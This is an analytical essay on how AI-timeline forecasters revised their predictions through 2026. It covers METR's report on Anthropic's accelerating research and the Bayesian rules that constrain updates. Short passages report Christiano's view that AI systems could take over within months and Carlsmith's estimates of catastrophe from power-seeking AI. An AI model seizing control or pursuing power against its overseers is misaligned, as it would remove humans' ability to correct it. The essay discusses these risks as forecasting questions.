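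The forecasters reserved some weight for the model being wrong. Brendan Halstead's results from the model were a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he reduced to 60% and 80%. Giving about 20% weight to an alternative with chances of 20% and 40% by those dates would produce the same reduction. Lifland also moved his forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model.

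### Building a replacement after the surprise

The next surprise was in the opposite direction. In its November 2026 assessment, METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model-based forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. Both Halstead and Lifland had allowed for unknown errors by moving their forecasts later, so their allowances did not cover progress that was faster than expected.

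Before discarding a timeline model over a surprising measurement, a forecaster should ask how good the measurement is. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3. Infobae also reports METR's caution that its index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. A speed-up near 1.3 would have surprised few people. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates Kokotajlo had partly relied on, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year, according to thezvi.

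In response, Lifland and colleagues kept the old model but discarded every simulated future that didn't match the 1.7. They also extrapolated several simpler trends and looked for the assumptions that had misled them, without reaching firm conclusions. Their forecasts here are for the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI.

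| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Old model, keeping only futures that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Trend in AI systems' research judgment | July to September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Trend in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

Filtering the old model assumes that it was right and that an unlikely future happened. If the model was wrong, the few futures that survive may be ones in which extreme inputs happen to produce the same effect as the real cause, and their later course could be badly misleading. The filtered model's forecast is also very sensitive to the other conditions imposed on it. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, its dates moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 is slower than most of the surviving futures had implied.

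After a surprise, anyone can design a replacement model that makes the result certain. Suppose a forecaster had reserved 10% for an unspecified alternative that gave the observed 1.7 a 20% chance, while their main model gave it 4%. The result would raise the alternative's probability to 36%. If they instead wrote the alternative afterwards so that it predicted 1.7 with certainty, and still gave it a 10% prior, its probability would rise to 74%, with the extra confidence coming entirely from having seen the result.

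Frequent rebuilding also makes a forecast follow noise. A team that checks ten independent quantities each quarter, and rebuilds its model after any result the model gave at most a 4% chance, would rebuild in about a third of all quarters even if the model were perfect. The AI Futures Project had already released a new model in December 2025, when progress seemed slower than in *AI 2027*. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, it moved the key milestones back by about three years. Within a year, progress was surprisingly fast instead.

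The August change of anchors is easier to defend than one made in response to a surprise, because Kokotajlo and colleagues had named the replacements, and given a reason for preferring uplift, before they saw what dates the new anchors would give. In the comments on their April update, they had written that a solid trend in uplift would be much better than METR's trend, and that revenue might work too. Of the methods in the table above, self-reported uplift is the closest to what they chose in August, and it gives the latest date.

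A forecaster who builds a new model should keep the old one and use both to predict the next results. The surprise that prompted the new model shouldn't count as evidence for it. February 2027 will be an early but not decisive test of the filtered model. If the month passes without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the filtered model's odds against models that expected a later date will fall only by a factor of about two. All these forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

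## How forecasters have revised their timelines in practice

The AI Futures Project publishes its model's inputs, so readers can see which inputs changed a forecast date. Other forecasters mostly publish an old figure, a new figure and some reasons, without saying how much each reason contributed to the change. Readers can still divide the new odds by the old odds to get the Bayes factor that a revision implies.

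| Forecaster | Event | Old | New | Implied factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, August 2022 | Transformative AI by 2036 | 15% | 35% | 3.1 |
| Samotsvety, 2022–23 | AGI within about 20 years | 32% | 50% | 2.1 |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | Full automation of AI research before 2029 | 25% | 15% | 0.5 |
| Lifland, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 | at most about 18% | at least 50% | at least 4.6 |

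These factors are much smaller than the factor of 37 needed to raise the calendar-year prior from 2.6% to 50%. Nobody in the table started close to 2.6%.

### Cotra and Samotsvety

In August 2022, two years after the biological anchors report, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. Some of her reasons had little to do with new AI systems. She had settled on a more specific and somewhat lower bar for "transformative", centred on automating research, and had come to think that training on short tasks might be enough. She also cited deep learning's continued improvement with scale and some results that had come sooner than she expected.

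Lowering the bar makes an early date more likely, but it isn't evidence about AI. Suppose that change alone would have raised her forecast from 15% to 25%. Her other reasons, including deep learning progress, would then account only for the rise from 25% to 35%, which multiplies the odds by just 1.6.

In September 2022, Samotsvety's forecasters gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years. In the forecast that Epoch AI collected for its January 2023 review, their median was 2043. Epoch AI attributes the change largely to the team's shift from outside-view to inside-view models.

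Shifting weight between outside-view and inside-view models also requires evidence. Suppose the team's outside-view models gave AGI a 10% chance by 2043 and its inside-view models gave 60%. An overall forecast of 32% would then put 44% of the weight on the inside view, and a forecast of 50% would put 80% on it. Moving from the first weighting to the second requires evidence about five times as likely under the inside-view models as under the outside-view models. The new forecast is not a measure of AI progress in late 2022.

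### Greenblatt's update after GPT-5

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt moved his AGI forecast to later dates, even though AI was improving faster than before. METR's 50% time horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. But Greenblatt had seen a reasonable case for much faster progress, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by then, whereas GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

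Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives probabilities for two dates, which show how three periods were treated in the forecast.

| Full automation of AI research | Start of 2025 | August 2025 | New divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% | 0.6 |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% | 1.1 |

On these figures, the progress of 2025 was twice as likely if automation comes in 2029–2032 as if it comes before 2029, and about as likely if it comes after 2032 as in 2029–2032. Greenblatt thought steady fast progress was a reason to trust the trend for longer, which would have raised the chance of automation by 2033, but he gave more weight to the absence of a jump.

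He argued against the early dates because several steps would have to come first. He gave only about a 25% chance that AI would succeed at 80% of month-long tasks by the start of 2028, since the length of tasks it can complete would have to double every 96 days. After that, he thought automating research engineering would probably take more than a year, and automating the rest of AI research perhaps another three to 18 months.

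A reader asked whether Greenblatt was updating too much on one release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run instead of as capable as possible. That would make GPT-5 weaker evidence about the whole field. But this objection affects only part of Greenblatt's argument, because he was also judging the other models released that year.

He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days from then on. At that rate, the longest horizon would have grown from GPT-5's three and a half hours on METR's enlarged task set to about nine hours by April 2026. It actually reached roughly 17 hours.

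Forecasts can change without new evidence, as the comments on the April 2026 update by Kokotajlo and colleagues show. One forecaster, apparently Greenblatt, wrote that his median for superhuman coding was closer to Kokotajlo's than to Lifland's. After checking his numbers, he said he was actually close to Lifland and added that his views weren't very stable on reflection. Kokotajlo and Lifland were about two years apart at the time, so he may have shifted by a year after a second look at the same evidence.

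### The AI Futures Project's medians

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while his team was writing *AI 2027*. They kept the scenario's date at 2027 because he still considered it the most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Other team members had later medians, and the article suggests reading *AI 2027* as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

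| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their timelines earlier, partly because they had shortened their estimate of the time horizon's doubling time. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

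A rough calculation shows the size of these two changes. The 80% horizon was about three hours in April 2026, and a year of work is about 2,000 hours, so reaching three years takes 11 doublings. At 5.5 months each, that is 60 months. At four months each it is 44, and lowering the requirement to one year brings it down to about 38. (The team's model has later doublings come faster, so its dates are earlier than these.)

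Kokotajlo may have counted Claude Opus 4.6 twice. Its measured horizon supported the shorter doubling time, and he also lowered the threshold the trend had to reach because the model impressed him. That is fair if he was impressed by something the horizon doesn't measure, such as the model's practical usefulness, but he doesn't say in the post what impressed him.

The team also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that research would soon be automated. The team argued that if nobody at these companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do expect it must be at least weak evidence in favour.

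By August the authors thought their timelines had become only slightly shorter, although Kokotajlo's median had moved by more than half a year. Their new evidence included surveys in which Anthropic employees reported that AI's speed-up of their coding had risen from 1.25 times to four times in seven months. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the amount by which the speed-up exceeded 1 was doubling every two months, or every 3.5 months after correcting for an unusually good model. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, so their forecasts are not fully independent.

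### METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic

METR published the report that prompted the next round of revisions on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free.

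METR's central finding was a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's internal capability index. According to The Indian Express, employees using the best internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

The 1.9 figure depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the number is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. In the first case, some of the acceleration isn't real. If the rate was 1.4 and AI caused 80% of the extra speed, AI would have sped up progress by a factor of about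 1.3, the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for the year.

Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had submitted about 100 pages. According to thezvi, the redactions covered a detailed description of the data and the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. METR published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

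Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. METR's team also had some disagreements, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

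Most people who revised their timelines were therefore updating on METR's judgment, not on the evidence itself. How much they should update depends on how likely METR was to report a doubling if none had occurred. That probably wasn't very likely, since METR has a good reputation and was openly uncertain, but they should still update less than someone who had seen the data.

### The reactions

In the AI Futures Project's November update, Lifland and colleagues all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They named METR's report as their biggest single source of evidence.

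Lifland's previous median had been around 2030. His exact probability for 2027 isn't in the post, but his August forecast gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance by June 2027 and 50% by January 2030. If the probability rises evenly between those dates, it was about 18% by the end of 2027. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a later milestone, so its probability can't have been higher than 18%. Moving from 18% to 50% means multiplying the odds by 4.6.

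A factor of that size is reasonable if the speed-up was as large as the team inferred. For example, a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI might have had an 11% chance if a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in 2027, and a 2.4% chance otherwise. The average over both cases is just under 4%, which is consistent with the highest probability that any of the team's models had given such a speed-up. The measurement is the weak point, because a 1.3-fold speed-up would justify a much smaller factor.

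Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She works at METR but took no part in the project and hadn't seen the unredacted version. Her argument is that doubling overall progress requires speeding up researchers by far more than two:

1. Progress comes from more training computation and from better algorithms. Computation didn't accelerate, so algorithms had to improve more than twice as fast. Her range is two to three times.
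2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work has to increase by the *square* of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more work, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

This is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's employees reported. But squaring makes the result very sensitive to the first number. If overall progress sped up only 1.4 times, and better algorithms normally account for half to two-thirds of it, the first two steps give about 2.6 to 3.2 instead of four to nine. Cotra called the tenfold figure very uncertain, and also wrote that naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year.

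Paul Christiano, now a member of OpenAI's board, gave the most extreme forecast. Speaking for himself, he said there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people, or someone or something would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which quotes him, calls the possibility of an overthrow by May an outlier view even among people who worry about such risks. According to thezvi, Christiano also thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months at the current pace, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

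This isn't enough to calculate a factor. "A reasonable chance" could mean 5% or 40%, and a disaster is a different event from the arrival of transformative AI, to which he had once given a 25% chance by 2040. By his advance estimate, an olympiad gold would have raised that only to 40%, so most of the change must have come from later evidence.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, made only a minor update and thought many others were updating late, pointing to earlier evidence. Six weeks before, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had reported an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5. He adds that the card for a Haiku model had put the acceleration on Anthropic's index at about 1.7.

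Mowshowitz also warned against overreacting. He puts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. When growth is exponential, a small error in the measured acceleration can change the forecast date by a lot. A forecaster can also update both too late and too far. If the evidence available in September justified 30% and METR's report justified 35%, someone who went from 10% to 60% after the report made both mistakes.

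Not everyone revised their timelines. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who thought the report was "missing too much". Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, contrasts such forecasts with his records of real work. He uses little Anthropic data because the company hasn't released comparable figures, so his records and METR's finding could both be right about different companies. They could also both be right about the same company, because METR's doubling is for well-specified tasks and Naam objects that real work is seldom well specified.

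### What moved people, and what they had named beforehand

From 2025 onwards, these forecasters revised their timelines far more in response to AI's progress at coding and AI research than to anything else. This progress is relevant to the milestones they forecast, which are mostly about automating software and research. It is less relevant to AGI, which must also do work that companies can't check automatically. Getting from an automated researcher to AGI depends on how much further AI speeds up its own development, which is a separate claim.

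Davidson, who wrote the 2021 outside-view report, revisits the question in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He updates strongly towards AI fully automating AI research soon, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards, since computing power for experiments could still become a bottleneck. He also avoids counting the observed acceleration twice. The less of it a reader attributes to AI's help, the more they should attribute to a given amount of research effort producing more progress than expected, though both explanations can be partly true.

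Few forecasters had said in advance what would change their minds. Christiano did so most clearly, with his olympiad forecast. The AI Futures Project did something similar in August 2026, when it published a model that gave the speed-up a specific, very low probability. Greenblatt had described fast progress beforehand, but he didn't give the eight-hour figure until his post after GPT-5, where he offered it as an example of what such progress "might have looked like".

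Anthropic also set a criterion in advance. Its safety policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, if AI's contribution could plausibly explain the speedup. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. A threshold is more useful if the forecaster also specifies who will measure it and how.

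These forecasts all retain little of the outside view. Cotra's 2022 figures of 35% by 2036 and 50% by 2040 imply a 23% chance of transformative AI between 2036 and 2040 if it hasn't arrived before then. The calendar-year model with a first-trial probability of 1/300 would give AGI about a 1% chance over the same four years. Davidson's 2026 post doesn't use the 2021 prior and relies entirely on how AI research works.

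What remains of the outside view is mostly in the late tails of the forecasts. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave 90th percentiles for an Automated Coder ranging from April 2030 for Kokotajlo to January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland. Nobody derived those later dates from a reference class, but they allow for the whole inside-view account being wrong, which is also a reason to keep an outside-view prior. Giving such a prior a small weight changes the forecast only modestly. If an inside-view model gives AGI an 80% chance by 2036, putting a tenth of the weight on the calendar-year figure of 2.6% lowers the forecast to 72%. But that weight would also keep the forecast from rising much above 90%, however high the inside-view probability went.

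## Checking a series of updates for consistency

Some of the revisions by Cotra, Lifland and others were large, which might suggest that their earlier reasoning was poor. Probability theory provides a partial test of this, because it limits how far forecasters can *expect* to move.

### Conservation of expected evidence

Let H be the claim that AGI arrives by 2036, and let E be some evidence that a forecaster is about to receive, such as a model passing a certain test. H can be true with or without E, so

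P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

The right-hand side of the second line averages the two probabilities the forecaster might hold afterwards, weighting each by how likely they are to end up holding it. Today's probability must therefore equal the probability they expect, on average, to hold later. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gave this rule its name.

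Suppose the forecaster gives AGI by 2036 an 8% chance, thinks the model has a 20% chance of passing, and would raise their forecast to 24% if it passed. To be consistent, they must lower it to 4% if the model fails, because 0.2 × 24% + 0.8 × 4% = 8%. If they would stay at 8% after a failure, at least one of their numbers is wrong.

Yudkowsky's example of breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who described the trials of accused witches in 1631. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt and a virtuous life as proof too, since witches would pretend to be good. A forecaster makes the same mistake by concluding that AGI is closer when a company releases an impressive new model, and also when the company is silent for a long time, because it must be hiding something.

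The rule also limits large increases. Suppose the forecaster at 8% thinks they have a chance *q* of later reaching 50%. Those futures contribute *q* × 50% to the average, and the other futures can't contribute less than zero. So *q* × 50% is at most 8%, and *q* is at most 16%. In general, the chance that a probability will grow *x*-fold is at most 1/*x*. This limit applies to reaching 50% at any time, because the forecaster could stop updating on the day they first reached it and the average would still have to be 8%.

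| AGI by 2036, today | Ever reaching 20% | Ever reaching 50% | Ever reaching 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (Davidson's headline figure, end of 2020) | at most 40% | at most 16% | at most 10% |
| 4.6% (the same, start of 2026) | at most 23% | at most 9% | at most 6% |
| 2.6% (calendar years, end of 2026) | at most 13% | at most 5% | at most 3% |

The true chances are usually lower than these limits, which a forecaster reaches only if the probability falls to zero in every other future. For example, a forecaster who is now at 8% and will end up at either 50% or 4% has about a 9% chance of reaching 50%.

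There is no similar limit on halving. A forecaster at 8% can have a 60% chance of falling to 4% if they also have a 40% chance of rising to 14%.

Davidson's model alone could not raise a forecast from 8% to 50% before AGI arrived, so a forecaster who made that change used evidence that the model leaves out. The 16% limit therefore applies to everything the forecaster believed in 2020, including how much they expected to learn from watching AI systems improve.

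### Carlsmith's case for worrying early

Joe Carlsmith, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to fear of AI in a 2023 essay. He had noticed that whenever a better model came out, many people became much more worried that AI would cause a catastrophe. That makes sense for people who hadn't expected such a good model. But anyone who had expected AI to keep improving, and could have predicted that better systems would frighten them, should have been more worried already.

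His example was GPT-6, which was then more than three years away. Suppose someone thinks GPT-6 has an 80% chance of being frighteningly capable, and would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their overall figure should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But in 2023 they might say 10%, because they haven't seen anything frightening yet. If they did try to imagine a frighteningly capable GPT-6, they might raise the chance of catastrophe in that case only to 20%, which would make their overall figure 18%.

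Carlsmith shows that someone who updates inconsistently could lose money. In his example, a person thinks the probability of catastrophe would be 20% if GPT-6 turned out to be frighteningly capable. They agree in advance that, in that case, they will sell a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe for $30. This looks like a good deal because they expect the ticket to be worth $20. But when they see GPT-6, they raise their probability to 50% and have to sell the ticket for $30, though they now value it at $50.

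He had made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that AI systems capable of causing one would exist by then at 65%. Together these figures implied that if such systems were built, he would be about 92% sure of avoiding catastrophe. He realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that, and more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

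Carlsmith blames the gap on gut reactions, which respond to what is concrete and close. Young men who go to war may know that they will probably see friends die, and still be unprepared when it happens. He also describes reading a 2023 paper about 25 AI characters in a small simulated town who organised a Valentine's Day party. As he read, he felt himself taking the idea that our own world is a simulation more seriously. Yet a year earlier, he would have said that he was very likely to see something like this. He was surprised at a gut level by something he would have predicted, so his surprise was not a sign of strong new evidence.

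One objection is that fear felt up close may be mistaken, and Carlsmith accepts this for some cases. A person with a phobia of flying knows they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate now to match. Carlsmith generally trusts his later self about AI because that self will have seen more. If advanced AI turns out to feel less frightening than he expected, he should take that as evidence too.

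Whether a forecaster should trust the later reaction about AGI dates depends on what prompts it. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) ran a controlled experiment and studied betting and financial markets. In each setting, people reacted too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones. One impressive demonstration is usually a weak signal about when AGI will arrive, so forecasters who see one probably move their dates too far. Five years of results that keep beating predictions are a stronger signal, and forecasters may well give them too little weight.

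Forecasters can use Carlsmith's argument to check their own numbers today. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2036 an 8% chance. They also think there is an even chance that by the end of 2028 AI will complete month-long research projects unaided. If that happened, they would raise their AGI forecast to 40%. That scenario alone contributes 20 percentage points to their expected future forecast, so 8% is too low if the other two numbers are right. They have to raise the 8%, lower their chance of seeing such an AI, or decide that 40% would be an overreaction, but the arithmetic doesn't determine which.

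Carlsmith adds that forecasters shouldn't keep an old number just to be consistent. If a forecaster gave 0.1% last year and the evidence now supports 10%, they should admit that the old figure was probably wrong, even though it implied at most a 1 in 100 chance of such a rise.

### Whether to "just update all the way"

The rule restricts only the *average* of a forecaster's possible later probabilities, so many likely small rises can balance one unlikely large fall. Some people take the rule further and say that a forecaster whose probability has risen steadily for years should jump to where the trend leads. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* calls this an understandable mistake.

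Suppose AGI will arrive in 2036 if AI progress continues until then, but won't arrive by then if progress stalls first, and that there is a 10% chance of a stall each year. With ten years left, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Each year without a stall divides the probability by 0.9.

| Years left | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2036 if nothing has stalled | 35% | 43% | 53% | 66% | 81% | 100% |

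A forecaster who used this model would have a 90% chance of raising their estimate each year. After four years of increases, the correct estimate would be 53%, even if friends might urge them to go straight to 100%, because progress could still stall in the remaining six years. About two-thirds of forecasters who started on this path would eventually have to lower their estimate to zero.

A low probability can still be likely to rise. Carlsmith describes an example he got from Grace, in which someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downstream. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile downstream will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill them, so their chance of death is 8%. There is an 80% chance that they will see no sign and raise their estimate of the chance of death to 10%, even though they think they will probably survive. Seeing no sign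 would not justify raising it to 50%.

Non-arrival usually has the opposite effect, lowering the forecast a little each year. In Davidson's model, these small falls balance the rare jump to 100% if AGI arrives. If a forecaster expects both continued progress and continued non-arrival, their forecast may therefore drift up or down.

Jumping to the end of a trend is sometimes right. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* describes the case of someone whose forecast relies on one specific obstacle. If a forecaster thinks AGI is far off *only* because machines can't do original mathematics, and machines then do it, the forecaster has no reason to abandon the late date gradually.

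A steady trend can also come from counting the same evidence more than once, in which case the forecaster has already moved too far. A commenter on the same post imagines someone hearing several experts announce a new belief, one after another, when they may all have seen the same evidence. Someone who updated on METR's report on Anthropic, and again on each forecaster who shortened their timelines because of it, should lengthen their own timelines a little.

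To tell slow updating from a justified drift, one needs results from many questions. For example, one could collect every case where forecasters gave a probability of 30% while their forecasts were rising. If about 30% of those events later happened, the slow rise was justified. If 60% happened, the forecasters should have updated faster.

A person can be a worse forecaster than the crowd even if the crowd keeps moving towards their forecasts. Suppose a crowd gives 20 events an 80% chance each, and 16 of them happen. If one person gave each event 95%, the crowd would move towards their forecast 16 times. Yet their average squared error would be 0.183, worse than the crowd's 0.160, because they were too confident about the four events that didn't happen.

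### Fixed dates and median dates

Conservation of expected evidence applies to the probability of AGI by a fixed date, but not to the median date, the year by which a forecaster gives AGI an even chance. However, forecasters and newspapers mostly report medians.

Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance each year and never changes that figure. At the end of 2026, their median is 13.5 years away, in mid-2040. If 2027 passes without AGI, as they expect, their median moves to mid-2041. This shift has a 95% chance of happening, but they can't correct for it in advance, because mid-2041 is not their median today. Their probability of AGI by the end of 2040 does satisfy the rule. It starts at 51.2%, and a year later it has a 5% chance of being 100% and a 95% chance of being 48.7%, for a weighted average of 51.2%.

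In Davidson's calendar-year model, the median date for AGI moves even faster. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the median was 363 years away at the end of 2020 and will be 369 years away at the end of 2026. It therefore moves 12 years later in six years, from 2383 to 2395. Half of that shift is the passing of time, and the other half comes from updating on six more failures.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a "moving horizon" bias, in which forecasters place AGI roughly 15 to 25 years away no matter when they make the forecast. The finding rests on little data, and the pattern isn't irrational in itself. A forecaster who always gave AGI the same yearly chance, between 2.7% and 4.5%, would produce it. The pattern is more suspicious over several decades, because failures should lower the yearly chance and progress should raise it, so the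 horizon would stay fixed only if the two happened to cancel.

### Augenblick and Rabin's test

Conservation of expected evidence concerns the direction of a change. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned it into a test of how *much* people change their minds. They define two quantities for a probability *p*:

- Movement is the sum of the squared changes in *p*. Going from 20% to 30% and back adds 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02.
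- Uncertainty is *p* × (1 − *p*). It is greatest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and zero when the answer is known.

For someone who updates correctly, expected movement must equal the expected reduction in uncertainty. The proof is short. Call the later probability *p*′, and write E for the average over everything the forecaster might learn. Since E[*p*′] = *p*,

expected movement = E[(*p*′ − *p*)²] = E[*p*′²] − *p*²

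expected reduction in uncertainty = *p* − *p*² − E[*p*′ − *p*′²] = E[*p*′²] − *p*²

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who tosses two coins and wants two heads. The probability starts at 25%. Half the time the first coin lands tails and the probability falls to zero, for a movement of 1/16. Otherwise it rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, for a movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

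A forecaster who gives AGI by 2036 an 8% chance has an uncertainty of 0.08 × 0.92, or about 0.074. Their expected movement is also 0.074 over the whole period until the answer is known, and at most that over any shorter period. A single jump from 8% to 50% has a movement of 0.42², or about 0.176, which is more than twice the expected total for the whole period.

This doesn't prove that the forecaster reasoned badly, because an average allows large exceptions. Suppose the forecaster's estimate has a 16% chance of rising to 50% and an 84% chance of falling to zero. If it rises to 50%, the forecaster then learns the answer.

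| Source of movement | Chance | Movement | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump from 8% to 50% | 16% | 0.176 | 0.028 |
| From 50% to the answer | 16% | 0.250 | 0.040 |
| Fall from 8% to zero | 84% | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Total | | | 0.074 |

Perfectly rational forecasters with this view would jump from 8% to 50% about one time in six. Augenblick and Rabin's general limit allows even more movement, which they measure as the sum of squared changes in probability. To reject rational updating with 95% confidence for one forecaster who started at 8%, we would need a total movement of about 1.5, equivalent to going from 8% to 50% five times and back four times.

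Their limit is conservative because it covers every possible way of receiving evidence. For particular paths, the earlier corollary can give a tighter limit. Suppose someone's forecast swings from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Each rise has at most a two-thirds chance, and each fall has at most a seven-eighths chance because the probability that AGI won't arrive has to grow from 70% to 80%. All ten swings together have less than a 0.5% chance. The general test would not flag them, because the total movement is only 0.2, close to the expected 0.16.

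Too little movement in a single path does not prove that the forecaster made a mistake. In the example with the yearly chance of a stall, a forecaster who updates correctly and climbs from 35% to 100% has a movement of about 0.05, although the expected movement was 0.23. The expected movement is higher because it is an average that includes forecasters who climbed most of the way and then fell to zero.

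The test works much better on many questions at once. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters, who had predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved about 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. Forecasters who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. In sports markets on the betting exchange Betfair, movement and uncertainty reduction were close to equal after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid fluctuations.

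The 20% figure is evidence against the common view that forecasters generally update too slowly. But it is an average over geopolitical questions, where much of the news is weak evidence. People who overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence could update too much in an ordinary month and too little during a revolution.

Nobody can run the full test on AGI forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using it only when total movement is at least 3, and a forecast that starts at 8% has an expected movement of 0.074, so the test would need about 41 such questions. AGI by 2036 is only one question, and asking 41 people about it wouldn't help much because they all read the same news. A forecaster could instead test themselves on short-term questions about benchmarks and revenue, and use the result as a rough guide to how they tend to update.

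The test doesn't carry over to dates either. Augenblick and Rabin show that *any* sequence of expected values can be rational if we don't know how uncertain the person was. Repeated moves between 0.01 and 0.99 are very unlikely if the only possible outcomes are 0 and 1, but may be ordinary if outcomes range from −1,000 to 1,000. Similarly, someone who moves their expected AGI date by ten years may have thought the possible dates spanned a century.

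### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times since 2016. It asks them about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. This is harder to reach than AGI because it includes physical tasks. It also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the latest medians, from December 2024.

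| Survey | Every task: median | Years away | Every occupation: median | Every task by 2042 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | | |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 | 2164 | 29% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 40% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 50% |

The last column converts the series into estimates for 2042 so that the rule applies. The 2022 respondents gave about 12% by 2030 and 40% by 2050, and the 2023 respondents gave 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Each estimate for 2042 comes from a straight line between that survey's two points.

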